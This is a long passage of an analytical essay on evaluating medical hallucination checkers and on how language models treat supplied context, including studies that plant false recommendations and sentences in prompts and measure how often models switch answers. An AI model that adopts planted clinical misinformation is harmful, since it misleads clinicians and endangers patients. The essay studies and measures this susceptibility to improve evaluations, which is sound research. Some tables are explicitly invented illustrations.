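Suppose again that a clerk has filed another patient's kidney report under the woman's name. A doctor writes "left kidney mass" in a note on her, and colleagues copy the phrase into four more. A specialist then looks at the scan and writes that the kidney is normal. If a later summary mentions the mass, five notes support it and one contradicts it. Because of the filing error, a checker that follows the majority of notes will miss the hallucinated mass and raise a false alarm about a correct statement that the kidney is normal.

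VeriFact's agreement figures can't reveal such mistakes, because the clinicians who set the reference labels read the same notes.

Copied text also makes a diagnosis look better supported than it is. VeriFact accepted that the man with the infected bile duct had chronic lung disease, citing several entries by nurses and physicians that mentioned it. That is a good reason if each of them assessed him independently. If each assessment had a 10% chance of wrongly recording the disease, three independent assessments would all be wrong only 0.1% of the time. If the second and third notes were copies of the first, the chance that all three were wrong would still be 10%. VeriFact removes entries with identical wording, but it still counts a rephrased copy as another entry.

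A checker could give more weight to recent notes. Chung and colleagues tried listing the entries by relevance or by date, and since no format was clearly best, they suggest that Llama made little use of the dates. That may be slightly too pessimistic, because on Llama's claims the best search method reached 88.8% with dated entries and 86.0% without dates. But these tests weren't designed around corrected diagnoses, so they provide little evidence on whether the model would rely on a correction over five older copies of the mistake.

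### False recommendations in discharge notes

Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested how models respond to errors in records (*The Lancet Digital Health*, February 2026). According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*, they took misinformation from social media and public forums, inserted a single false recommendation into real discharge notes, and wrote false claims into 300 simulated cases that physicians had validated.

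HealthExec and the University of Nebraska Medical Center report that the study covered 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, but Mount Sinai reports nine models and more than a million prompts.

Models accepted errors in discharge notes more often than errors in social media posts, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Zhou and colleagues similarly found that models adopt a false claim more readily from an authority than from a patient. *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation* adds that larger models tended to be less susceptible, with exceptions. Supporting a false claim with a fallacious argument usually made models less likely to accept it, but an appeal to authority made them more likely to.

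These results are worrying for any system that treats notes as correct, because a summary that repeats a false recommendation from a note will pass the check.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the source. Accurate clinical text surrounded the false recommendations in the discharge notes, while the social media posts were informal and probably contained other kinds of falsehood. Zhou and colleagues handled this better by attributing the same claim to different sources. Every prompt in Omar and colleagues' study also contained misinformation, so models may reject more claims from social media, whether true or false, without being better at recognising errors in them.

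### How much inference counts as support

Even with an accurate record, evaluators must decide how far a statement may go beyond the record's wording. *Beyond Literal Summarization* measured far fewer hallucinations when its checker also accepted paraphrase and reasonable inference. It argues that requiring a literal match penalises good clinical writing.

In the paper's sample consultation, a man with stomach pain says that he takes Zestril, and the clinical note lists lisinopril, the generic name for the same drug. He also mentions a penicillin allergy, and the note includes a plan to treat him without penicillin if he has a bacterial infection. A clinician would want both details in the note, but the literal rule counts both as hallucinations, the second because the doctor never gave the allergy as a reason for choosing an antibiotic.

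The same note also shows the danger of a looser rule. It gives the man's age as 54, but nobody mentions his age in the conversation. He says he smoked for about fifteen years, which the note records as "a 15 pack-year history". A pack-year is one pack a day for a year, so the figure is right only if he smoked a pack a day, and the doctor never asked how much he smoked. The figure looks like a normal clinical rewording, and doctors use pack-years to assess the risk of lung disease. The paper's list of scored claims includes neither the age nor the pack-years, so it is unclear whether the looser rule would have caught them.

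The looser rule accepted the statement that the man was "alert, in no acute distress". The paper calls this a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs, but the conversation contains no vital signs. The rule also accepted a plan to consider referring him to a specialist if his symptoms persisted. That may be good practice, but the note includes it even though the doctor never suggested it.

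*Beyond Literal Summarization* maintains that the looser rule doesn't let real fabrications through. As evidence from this consultation, it cites both rules' rejection of a family history of bowel cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, neither of which appears in the published note. Both claims are much easier to reject than an invented pack-year figure. The overall rates don't establish that the looser rule catches fabrications either. If human annotators would flag about 104 of every 1,000 claims and the looser checker flags 91, its recall is at most 88%, and it could be far lower if the two flagged different claims.

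Claims about causes are especially difficult to check because a record may contain both events but not the link between them. In one of VeriFact's published examples, the system accepted that a patient's mental state had changed because he took Ambien, a sleeping pill, in place of his methadone. It cited a nurse's note that he had taken the wrong drug but didn't address a physician's note that gave infection as the likely cause. *CuraView* acknowledges a similar weakness. Given a claim that doctors stopped a drug because kidney function improved, its system can't reliably tell whether the claim is sound or invented.

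Inferences can also come to be treated as facts as notes accumulate. In the sample consultation, the doctor orders a test for a bacterium that can cause ulcers and makes no diagnosis, but the note lists "peptic ulcer disease" without qualification. If that note enters the man's record, the next summary can mention the disease and pass even the strictest literal check.

*CuraView*'s separate grade for indirect support is a partial remedy. Its example is a patient who has taken metformin for a long time but has no recorded diagnosis of diabetes. Such a patient usually does have diabetes, but doctors also prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome. *CuraView* doesn't count the inferred diagnosis as a hallucination, but a hospital could use the grade to have a clinician confirm the diagnosis before anyone copies it into the next note.

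## When a model should follow its context, and whether models can be made to do so

Most entries in a patient's record are right, and a model usually has no other source for the information in them. If a laboratory reports a woman's potassium as 5.9 mmol/L, which is too high, nothing the model learned in training can confirm or refute the result. A model that ignored it because it was only text in a prompt would be useless to her doctors. The main reply to the criticism that models accept context too readily is that following the context is usually right. It looks foolish in experiments with false sentences because researchers deliberately chose sentences that were false.

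How much the model can check depends on what the supplied text is about. For a claim about the patient, such as the potassium result, it can check only whether the figure is possible and whether it fits the rest of the record. A potassium of 59 is probably missing a decimal point, and a normal result from an hour later would be a reason to repeat the test. If the figure passes both checks, the model should accept it.

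Claims about general medicine are different because the model can also draw on its training. When Zhou and colleagues told models that metoprolol is right for a heart attack whenever systolic pressure stays above 90, the models could compare that with what they had learned about the drug. The reply is weaker here, but it still has some force because guidelines change and a model may have learned an outdated one.

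Local rules fall in between. A model can't know from training whether a hospital has a certain protocol, but it can judge whether following the protocol would be safe. One invented rule in *MedMisBench* requires inhaled nitric oxide when a patient's blood oxygen is very low relative to the oxygen breathed in. A real hospital could have such a rule. Another requires that patients with pain in the upper right abdomen after an operation get blood thinners and surgery to remove a clot. On its face, that rule would send many patients to needless surgery, so a model should question it even if it is in the hospital's files.

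### How reliable does a source have to be?

Bayes' rule shows when a model should give up its own answer. Suppose a question has four options. Without added context, the model assigns a probability of 0.80 to the right option, A, 0.05 to a wrong option, B, and 0.15 to the other two combined. A source then asserts B. The source names the right option with probability r, and when it errs, it is equally likely to name any of the three wrong ones.

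The source would assert B with probability r if B were right, and with probability (1 − r) / 3 if A were right. The odds of B against A are therefore

0.05 × r : 0.80 × (1 − r) / 3.

The two sides are equal when r = 0.80 / (0.80 + 3 × 0.05), or about 84%. The table shows the result for several sources, taking all four options into account.

| Reliability of the source | Probability of B, which it asserts | Probability of A, the model's own answer | Chance that the likelier option is wrong |
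|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 27% | 62% | 38% |
| 84% | 46% | 46% | 54% |
| 95% | 75% | 21% | 25% |
| 99% | 94% | 5% | 6% |

If the source is right 95% of the time, the model should switch to B. B is wrong in this case, but the model has no way to detect that, and switching would give more correct answers over many such cases. If the source is right 70% of the time, the model should keep its original answer.

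The starting probabilities are roughly those of a strong model. GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning answered 81% of the *MedMisBench* questions correctly, and when Linzmayer and Elhadad ran it without the added false sentence, it chose the option that sentence supports about 5% of the time. But those are averages, and the break-even point depends on the model's confidence on each question. If the model gives A a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01, the source has to be 97% reliable. The source also has to be more reliable when the model considers its claim implausible. If A has 0.80 but B has only 0.001, the break-even point is 99.6%.

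The result also depends on the assumption that errors are spread evenly among the wrong answers, but sources often repeat the same popular misconception. If the source always gave B when it was wrong on this question, the break-even point would rise from 84% to 94%, and a 95% reliable source would barely justify switching.

A source's reliability also depends on the kind of claim. A discharge note may be excellent evidence of which drugs a patient took but much weaker evidence of whether those drugs suited her.

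### When switching isn't a mistake

A flip rate counts every switch from a right answer to a wrong one as a failure. In the focused version of *MedMisBench*, where the only added sentence is false, a model that ignored all added text would have a perfect score on this measure. A model could also raise its accuracy by exploiting the test's design and ruling out whichever option the added sentence supported.

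Outside the test, the ranking could be reversed. A model that is right on 80% of questions would reach 95% by always following a source that is right on 95%, but its flip rate would be worse than if it ignored the source. If the source were right on only 70%, ignoring it would be better than always following it. A high flip rate is therefore evidence of poor judgement only if sources of that kind are too unreliable to justify switching answers.

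This doesn't justify most of the flips that Zhou and colleagues recorded. Their reviewers considered 73% of a sample of the added sentences clearly false or irrelevant, so a medically competent reader could have rejected them. The models also followed sentences with no stated source nearly as often as those attributed to an authority. An unattributed sentence gives little evidence of reliability beyond its presence in the prompt, yet models often treated it as if it came from a source well above the break-even point.

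Debatable sentences seem to have done less harm than obvious falsehoods. Replies fell into the most dangerous group in 29 of 65 cases (45%) with a clear falsehood, 5 of 21 (24%) with a less clear one, and none of the 3 in which the sentence might have been true. The last two sets of cases are small, but the decline is what one would expect if some switches were defensible. A score that counts all switches equally does not show this difference.

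In many cases, the model could do better than choosing A or B by reporting that the protocol conflicts with what it learned about the drug in training and referring the question to a clinician to check. At the break-even point, A and B each have a 46% chance of being right, so either choice will be wrong more than half the time. Even with a 95% reliable source, switching is wrong in a quarter of cases. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as having a clinician check, the model should report the conflict whenever its better option has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. This applies to every source in the table except the 99% reliable one.

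Reporting every conflict would be a nuisance, though. If the model is right on 80% of questions, the source is right on 95%, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 24 questions in 100. The source will be right on 19 of those, so most of the warnings clinicians see will be caused by the model's mistakes. A useful model has to report conflicts selectively, which requires a reasonably accurate estimate of how likely it is to be wrong.

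### Memory against an altered document

A test of how well models judge when to follow their context needs cases where the document is right and the model is wrong, as well as the reverse. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) built such a test in *ClashEval*. They point out that a model could score well on a dataset containing only wrong documents by always ignoring the context.

The study used 1,294 questions in six fields, each written by GPT-4o from a page that contained the answer. Of these, 249 are about drug doses and come from UpToDate, a reference site that many clinicians use. Each model answered first without the page, then with the original page and with altered copies in which the dose was multiplied by factors from 0.1 to 10.

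One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation in adults. The page gives 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory and corrected this to 30 mg when given the page. When the page was changed to give an absurd dose of 3, 12 or 300 mg, GPT-4o kept its answer of 20 mg. When the page was changed to give 45 mg, which is plausible but exceeds the real limit by half, it answered 45 mg.

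The table covers all six fields and only the conflicts in which exactly one side was right.

| Model | Followed the document when it was wrong | Followed the document when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 86% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

If the models had adopted whatever they read, the two columns would be equal, but the gap ranges from 21 points for GPT-3.5 to 59 for Claude Opus. When the document was right, the models kept their own wrong answers in only 4% to 7% of cases. Not all language models accept documents this readily. Wu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues in which older models strongly preferred what they had learned in training.

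The models also followed a document less often when its value was further from the truth and when they had been more confident in their own answer, both of which matter in the Bayesian calculation. Confidence here means the probability that a model gave to the words of its answer. Its effect was modest, with a 10-point increase in that probability lowering the chance of following the document by at most 4.5 points.

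GPT-4 followed documents less often when the prompt asked it to use reasonable judgement than when the prompt told it to adhere strictly to the context. With the looser prompt, its own confidence also had more influence on whether it followed a document.

Extra documents had mixed effects. When Wu and colleagues added four more pages with similar content, the share of conflicts in which GPT-4o followed the document fell from 58% to 38% when the document was wrong, and from 90% to 87% when it was right. Claude Opus benefited much less, with its share falling from 29% to 24% for wrong documents and from 90% to 78% for right ones.

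These models are more than two years old, and the test contains far more errors than a reference site would. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's newer test of much the same question, GPT-5.4 also followed true sentences far more often than false ones.

### The price of making a model more sceptical

Wu and colleagues also tried a simple correction, which compared a model's confidence in its answers with and without the document and kept the more confident answer. Models were nearly always confident when they had a document to copy from, so the better version ranked each answer's confidence against that of other answers given under the same condition.

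GPT-4o then followed the document in about 21% of conflicts where the document was wrong, down from 61%. But it kept its own wrong answer in 17% of conflicts where the document was right, up from 4%. Its accuracy across both kinds of conflict rose from 62% to 75%. Llama 3 kept its own wrong answer in 38% of conflicts where the document was right, also up from 4%. The published error rates are half these, apparently because they are shares of both kinds of conflict combined.

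That average gives right and wrong documents equal weight, which is unrealistic for a good reference source. The published rates imply that the correction would lower GPT-4o's accuracy if the document were right in more than about three quarters of the conflicts. GPT-4o knew 58% of the drug doses from memory. If 95% of the pages were right and the errors were independent, the page would be right in

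(0.42 × 0.95) / (0.42 × 0.95 + 0.58 × 0.05) = 93%

of the conflicts with one right side. On drug doses, the correction would probably have done more harm than good.

The calculation changes as models improve. A model that gave 95% of the doses correctly without the pages would be right in half of its conflicts with those same pages, and a method that made it favour its own answers more often could then be worthwhile. How readily a model should override a source depends on the error rates of both, so a setting that suits one model may be wrong for its successor.

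### More deliberation

Zhou and colleagues tested whether models resist a false sentence better when they reason for longer. The table gives the results for the focused version.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Correct on original | Flip rate | Correct with one false sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None → medium | 74.9% → 81.3% | 39.6% → 36.1% | 47.8% → 53.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low → medium | 70.3% → 75.6% | 42.6% → 39.9% | 43.2% → 47.5% |
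| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low → high | 83.1% → 83.5% | 61.7% → 65.0% | 32.6% → 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Minimal → medium | 71.0% → 77.6% | 37.5% → 54.0% | 47.4% → 37.2% |

Longer reasoning helped GPT-5.4 and Claude slightly but made both Gemini models easier to mislead. The change for Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, is too large to come from its higher starting accuracy alone. Reasoning gave it more correct answers, and the extra ones may have been easier to flip. But even if all of them had flipped and the rest had behaved as before, its flip rate would have reached only about 43%.

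With more reasoning, Flash-Lite's flip rate rose from 42% to 68% for unattributed sentences and from 55% to 79% for sentences attributed to an authority, but stayed at 14% for sentences presented as a patient's belief. The model seems to have given more weight to statements it treated as authoritative rather than becoming easier to mislead in general, perhaps because a longer analysis has more room to build on a false premise. A model can therefore reason more carefully from its context and still do worse if it starts by accepting false statements.

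Longer reasoning usually helps when the prompt contains no planted falsehood. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks. For OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, more reasoning effort improved results on nearly all the benchmarks that could be scored automatically. The exceptions were PubMedQA, where the model answers from an abstract, and the *Med-HALT* test in which it has to reject every specific option. Both tasks are more like checking a statement than answering an ordinary exam question, but two exceptions among so many benchmarks could be chance.

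### A warning in the prompt

On a subset of 600 questions, Zhou and colleagues added a warning that the medical context might be false, outdated or misleading, and an instruction to ignore it if it conflicted with the case or with accepted medicine. Flip rates fell from 62.3% to 48.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 39.0% to 28.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 67.5% to 57.4% for Qwen3.6-27B.

Part of that improvement may be noise. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues ran the same subset without the warning, and Qwen's flip rate was 61.3%. Compared with that run, the warning lowered Qwen's rate by 4 points instead of 10. Claude's improvement shrinks from 10.5 points to 6.5, while Gemini's grows slightly to 15.5. The evidence that the warning helps is therefore strongest for Gemini.

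The warning also seems to have lowered Gemini's accuracy on the original questions, which contain no added sentence. Gemini scored 81.5% on them with the warning and between 84.2% and 86.0% in three runs without it. The warning may have led it to discount details of the case itself. The other two models showed no such drop.

Models given the warning still used some of the supplied text. In the version with a true sentence for the right option and false ones for the others, all three models became more accurate, by 3.5 to 6 points. There was no run with the warning and only a true sentence. *ClashEval* suggests that scepticism would reduce accuracy in that case, and in a hospital, where most added text is true, this would matter more than the flip rate.

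### Looking the claim up

A model that can search can look for more evidence instead of trusting either the sentence or its memory. In the Bayesian example, suppose the model finds a second, independent source that is as reliable as the first and supports A. The two sources cancel out, and A's probability rises to about 94%, higher than at the start because the other two options have become very unlikely.

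Zhou and colleagues tried this with the 93 questions from the hardest of their five sets. Each model planned its search, read web pages, checked whether the pages supported its claims and answered with citations. Gemini 3.1 Pro's flip rate fell from 81.5% to 16.1%, by far the largest improvement from any remedy they tried. Flash-Lite's fell from 78.3% to 40.7%.

The percentages are based on few answers because models initially got most of these questions wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 22 of 27 correct answers without search and 5 of 31 with it. Flash-Lite lost 18 of 23 without search and 11 of 27 with it. Chance can't plausibly explain Pro's improvement, but the difference between the two models is less certain.

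The questions are public, so a model might have found the answers online. That doesn't seem to have happened often, since search raised Pro's accuracy on the original questions only from 29% to 33%. Search apparently helped mainly by letting the model check the added sentence. But the procedure also included an instruction to verify sources, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test that instruction without the search tool.

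Flash-Lite's results show a limit to this remedy. Its flip rate fell only from 34.8% to 33.3% when the prompt contained competing sentences for all the options. Finding more evidence is of little use if the model can't distinguish reliable evidence from unreliable evidence. Web search also can't settle claims about the patient or local rules, because no public web page contains this morning's potassium result or the hospital's own protocol. Those claims could instead be checked against the laboratory system or the protocol itself.

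### Are stronger models harder to mislead?

The calculation suggests that a model with more knowledge should need a better source before it switches to a wrong option, because it gives that option a lower probability. GPT-5.4's results partly fit this pattern. It answered 93% of the US licensing exam questions correctly and gave up 25% of those answers after reading a false sentence. On the hardest set, it answered 24% correctly and gave up 55% of those answers. But on a large set of Indian entrance exam questions, it answered 81% correctly and gave up 47% of those answers, a larger share than on a set of expert questions where it scored much lower.

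Comparisons between models are less encouraging. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the most medical knowledge in *MedMisBench* but switched answers about as often as the weakest open models. In a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o followed wrong documents more often than every other model tested except GPT-3.5, even though it led a popular chatbot ranking. How a developer trains a model to treat its prompt may matter more than the model's medical knowledge.

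A model's strength helps much more when the prompt includes the truth as well as the false statement, as in the all-option version of *MedMisBench*. Stronger models are clearly better at choosing between conflicting statements, but they aren't reliably better at noticing that a lone statement is false.

Training on medical material doesn't seem to solve this. Warner and colleagues found that MedGemma 27B did better than Gemma 3 27B, the general model it was built from, on most of their medical benchmarks. Yet MedGemma had one of the two highest flip rates in *MedMisBench*. Zhou and colleagues didn't test Gemma 3, so medical training may have improved the model's resistance from an even lower level.

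*Medmarks* also runs all 10,000 *MedHallu* items on newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It measures F1, precision and the change in F1 when the model receives the abstract. The change in F1 shows how much a model gains from a source known to be right, but not whether it would resist a wrong one.

Flawed questions may limit what the best models can score on *MedHallu*. It takes its questions from PubMedQA, and a physician who reviewed a sample of that dataset for Warner and colleagues found some that made no sense, such as "Do a critical analysis of secondary overtriage to a Level I trauma center?" A program had turned the titles of papers into questions, which doesn't work for every title.

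Neither *MedMisBench* nor *Medmarks* includes a model released since the summer of 2026, so they don't show whether the newest models are better at resisting a single false sentence. The example of Gemini 3.1 Pro suggests that higher exam scores alone would not establish this.

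## How to control added context in an evaluation

The published experiments mostly vary one kind of context at a time. Pandit and colleagues supplied only true abstracts, and the focused version of *MedMisBench* adds only a false sentence. To find out which of the three positions describes a model, an evaluator has to test it on the same statements with true context, false context and text that should make no difference.

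### Five conditions

The statements come in pairs, one true and one false, about the same fact. For a woman with a healthy left kidney, the pair might be "The left kidney is normal" and "There is a lesion in the left kidney". The model judges each statement in a new session, because an earlier verdict would be supplied context. The instructions, the scan and the model's settings stay the same, and only the added text changes.

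| Condition | Example of the added text |
|---|---|
| No context | None |
| Irrelevant text | Directions to the hospital car park |
| True relevant context | Uptake in the left kidney follows the tracer's normal path into the urine |
| False relevant context | Uptake in the left kidney lies outside the tracer's normal path into the urine |
| Another patient's record | An accurate report, labelled as another patient's, of a tumour in that patient's left kidney |

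All four texts are the same length and go in the same place in the prompt. The relevant texts give evidence instead of repeating a statement, because otherwise the model would only have to match words.

Both statements in a pair get the same added text, so text that supports one contradicts the other. The three positions then predict different changes in recall and false alarms.

| Position | True relevant context | False relevant context | Another patient's record |
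|---|---|---|---|
| The model weighs context as evidence | Recall rises, false alarms fall or stay level | Little change | Little change |
| The model adopts whatever it reads | Recall rises, false alarms fall | Recall falls, false alarms rise | Recall falls, false alarms rise |
| Context only moves the threshold | Both rise or both fall | Both move the same way as with true context | Both rise or both fall |

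A model that weighs the supplied context as evidence and one that adopts it both improve when the context is true, so false context is needed to tell them apart. A real model may well mix these behaviors, so the size of each change in performance matters as well as its direction.

The irrelevant text is the best baseline for the other three types of context. Comparing it with no context measures the effect of a longer input. Comparing true relevant context with irrelevant text measures the effect of the added information. Another patient's record and the false relevant context both describe an abnormal left kidney, but only the false context attributes it to this woman. If both harm the model's answers equally, the model isn't taking account of whose record it was given.

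Linzmayer and Elhadad came closest to this design, but their baseline was the question alone, with no irrelevant text added. This probably matters little for their main result, because irrelevant text, such as directions to a car park, would be unlikely to push a model towards one particular wrong option. It would matter more for a detection task, where any extra text could make a model more likely to flag a hallucination.

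### Giving the answer away

A model can sometimes judge a statement without using the evidence. Some of the false lesion details that Nguyen and colleagues wrote may be implausible for any patient. Testing a model on the same statements without the scan would show how many it can reject from the wording alone. If its balanced accuracy is 65% without the scan and 70% with it, the scan accounts for 5 of the 20 points above chance.

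The added text also needs to be checked, in case it gives away the answer. The false diagnoses in *Med-StepBench* name an entirely different disease, so a model may be able to rule one out using only a correct description of the lesion. If a model does as well with the description alone as with the description and the scan, it can pass by comparing the description with the diagnosis, and the test no longer measures how well it reads images. For items like those in *MedHallu*, the evaluator can withhold the question and see whether the model still recognises the false answers.

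Test questions can also lack information needed to answer them. Linzmayer and Elhadad searched their 8,627 questions for phrases such as "see image" and found 590 (6.8%) that seem to refer to a picture missing from the dataset. The picture is missing in every condition, so its absence doesn't favour one over another. But without the picture, a model may rely more on an added sentence, so these questions could make models look more suggestible than they are.

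### Keeping retrieval honest

Results with oracle context can't be used to predict how well a system that retrieves its own documents will perform unless the evaluator also measures retrieval. To do this, people can label a sample of the retrieved passages as correct and relevant, irrelevant, false, or about somebody else, without seeing the model's verdicts. Scoring retrieval separately from the verdicts shows which of the two needs fixing.

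The collection searched for context must not contain the answers to the test. Nguyen and colleagues don't describe how they kept a test patient's own report out of the search for other patients' cases. The true statements come from that report, so the model could copy the label if the report were included. Removing reports by patient number catches the most obvious cases, but finding near-copies also requires comparing the text. The evaluator should also exclude anything written after the time at which the model is supposed to be making its judgment.

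Earlier steps of an analysis raise a similar problem. Nguyen and colleagues took the previous step from their verified statements, although they call it "the model's prior knowledge" in one passage. In use, a model would have only its own previous step, which may be wrong. The evaluator should run both versions and compare the results to measure how much the model's earlier mistakes hurt its performance.

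### Differences that come with the text

Changing the content of added text often changes other features, such as its length. Linzmayer and Elhadad put every added sentence after the answer options and attributed each assertion to the same source as the clinical claim it replaced. They also used identical instructions in all conditions, which they describe as a departure from the original *MedMisBench* evaluation. The assertions were still shorter than the clinical claims. The added sentences might also have had a different effect in another position, which could be checked by placing them before the question in part of the test.

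The difference in length was larger in Zhou and colleagues' study, because their all-option version adds several sentences instead of one. That version's flip rate may be lower because it includes the true sentence or because several competing claims make each other less convincing. A version with one true and one false sentence would help separate these explanations.

The way an image is presented can affect results as much as added text. When Nguyen and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-4B the PET and CT images separately, its F1 on the English statements about lesion details was 0.20. When they overlaid the images, as radiologists do, its F1 rose to 0.62, although neither version contained more information about the patient. An evaluator who adds another patient's images to the prompt therefore has to present the test patient's scan the same way as before.

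Evaluators should not test any model that helped filter the false statements, because this selection exaggerates the gain from context. If they do test one, they can report results on unfiltered statements alongside the filtered ones. They should also keep the share of false statements the same in every condition, preferably half, and publish that share with the results.

### Counting changes in both directions

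As the all-option results showed, a net change in accuracy can hide many changed verdicts. On the 1,544 expert-level questions in *MedMisBench*, GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning went from 56.5% correct to 69.0% in the all-option version. Its flip rate was 8.1%, meaning that about 71 of its right answers became wrong, so it must have corrected about 264 wrong ones. Neither accuracy nor the flip rate alone would show both the improvement and the 71 losses.

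McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses exactly these two numbers. Items with the same result in both conditions say nothing about which condition is better, so the test leaves them out. If context had no effect on accuracy, an item that changed would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like the toss of a coin. With b changes one way and c the other, the statistic is

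(b − c)² / (b + c).

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the value is (264 − 71)² / (264 + 71), or about 111. When fewer than about 25 items change, an exact calculation using coin-toss probabilities is safer.

In a detection task, the evaluator should test the effect of context separately on true and false statements. A combined accuracy test could show no difference if context added equal numbers of correct detections and false alarms.

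The percentages alone aren't enough to test whether a change is statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash's false-alarm rate on diagnoses in *Med-StepBench* rose from 33% to 58% with both kinds of context. If there were 50 true statements, the model rejected about 12 more of them with the added context. Whether that increase is significant depends on how many verdicts changed in total.

| Newly rejected | Newly accepted | Net change | McNemar statistic |
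|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 12 | 12.0 |
| 20 | 8 | 12 | 5.1 |
| 28 | 16 | 12 | 3.3 |

All three rows fit the same published rates, but the last would not be significant. Nguyen and colleagues could settle this by releasing the verdict on each statement.

McNemar's test also assumes that the items are independent. Statements about one patient aren't, because a scan that is hard to read affects all of them. In *Med-StepBench*, the anatomy step has about 105 statements per image. With m statements per image and a correlation ρ between verdicts on the same image, n statements carry about as much information as

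n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ were only 0.1, a test of 1,050 statements from ten images would be worth about 92 independent statements.

The simplest remedy is to use one true and one false statement per patient and test the two groups separately. If patients have more statements than that, the evaluator can calculate intervals with a bootstrap that samples whole patients. A program picks patients at random, with repeats allowed, keeps all their statements in all conditions, and recalculates the result. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

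Human ratings need the same care. Zhou and colleagues analyzed how harmful the wrong answers were, using 158 ratings of 89 replies. They adjusted for some reviewers being stricter than others, but they do not report adjusting for multiple ratings of the same reply, so their intervals may be somewhat too narrow.

Repeated runs on the same input, like those by Linzmayer and Elhadad, show how many verdicts change by chance. Zhou and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which removes most of this randomness but doesn't make an answer robust. A model could give the same answer ten times and still change it when the prompt includes irrelevant text, such as a passage about a car park. Adding irrelevant text therefore provides a useful baseline for changed verdicts even when repeated runs barely differ.

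### When the model may answer "not sure"

A checker that can decline to judge might be safer than one that has to guess. Pandit and colleagues tested this in *MedHallu* by adding "not sure" to the two possible verdicts. Each cell below gives the F1 score without the "not sure" option, then the score with it.

| Model | F1 without the abstract | Share answered | F1 with the abstract | Share answered |
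|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.619 → 0.762 | 27.9% | 0.852 → 0.888 | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.737 → 0.795 | 33.9% | 0.877 → 0.849 | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.607 → 0.666 | 98.4% | 0.841 → 0.836 | 100% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.484 → 0.488 | 99.7% | 0.424 → 0.402 | 99.4% |

Without the abstract, Qwen's F1 rose by 14 points, but it gave a verdict on only 27.9% of the items. The higher score must leave out the rest. Its F1 and precision imply a recall of about 70%. If half the answers were false, rejecting 70% of them would mean rejecting about 35% of all items, which is more than Qwen judged.

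Out of 1,000 false and 1,000 true answers, Qwen caught more than 500 of the false ones when it had to answer. With the "not sure" option, it judged only about 558 items. If half of those were false, it caught about 200 false answers and wrongly rejected about 40 true ones, compared with at least 160 when it had to answer. This could suit a hospital with staff to check the other 1,442 items, but the option didn't make Qwen the better detector that the rise in F1 suggests.

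Differences in coverage, the share of items a model judges, also distort the measured effect of context. When Qwen had to answer every item, the abstract raised its F1 by 23 points, but when "not sure" was an option, the gain was under 13 points. The gain was smaller because the abstract also raised Qwen's coverage from 28% to 87%, so the score with the abstract included many items that Qwen had skipped without it.

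When a model can abstain, context can appear to lower accuracy even though it helps. In an invented example, a model judges 100 items and gets 70 right without context and 84 right with it. When allowed to abstain, it answers 40 items without context and gets 36 right (90%), and answers 90 with context and gets 79 right (88%), so context appears to reduce accuracy slightly. But if 39 of the 40 answers it is most confident in with context are right, accuracy at equal coverage is 98% with context and 90% without.

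The evaluator should ask for a verdict and a confidence rating on every item, even if the finished system will be able to abstain. Scores with and without context can then be compared at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% coverage, without abstentions changing which items the model is tested on. Scoring only the items that the model answers in both conditions is less satisfactory, because it discards those that the model answers only when given context.

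Giving a model the option not to answer can change its verdicts even when it rarely uses that option. GPT-4o mini still answered 98.4% of the items, but its F1 rose by 6 points and its precision fell from 0.772 to 0.668. On balanced data, this implies that recall rose from 50% to 66% and the false alarm rate from 15% to 33%. Balanced accuracy stayed at about 67%, so the new wording seems to have lowered the model's threshold for flagging a hallucination. An evaluation therefore has to offer the option in every condition or in none.

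Some missing verdicts are accidental. R1-14B, the smallest model that Linzmayer and Elhadad tested, gave no usable answer to 3.8% of questions presented alone, 6.4% of those presented with a false assertion and 1.7% of those presented with a true clinical claim. Counting these replies as a separate outcome, instead of dropping them, keeps the set of questions the same in each condition.

### An invented evaluation, worked through

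The following figures are invented. An evaluator has one true and one false statement about each of 200 patients, and runs all 400 statements through one model under each of the five conditions.

| Condition | False statements rejected | True statements rejected | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 140 (70%) | 50 (25%) | 0.72 | 72.5% |
| Irrelevant text | 150 (75%) | 62 (31%) | 0.73 | 72% |
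| True relevant context | 178 (89%) | 36 (18%) | 0.86 | 85.5% |
| False relevant context | 84 (42%) | 112 (56%) | 0.42 | 43% |
| Another patient's record | 118 (59%) | 82 (41%) | 0.59 | 59% |

F1 rose from 0.72 with no context to 0.86 with true context. That comparison alone would suggest that the model uses evidence well, but the other rows change that conclusion.

There is some evidence that the irrelevant text slightly shifted the model's threshold, making it more likely to judge any statement false. On the true statements, 22 verdicts changed to "false" and 10 changed to "true", which gives a McNemar statistic of 4.5. On the false statements, 21 changed to "false" and 11 to "true", for a statistic of 3.1. When the evaluator repeated the no-context condition, 11 verdicts on the true statements changed one way and 9 the other, so ordinary variation produced many changes but almost no net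 shift.

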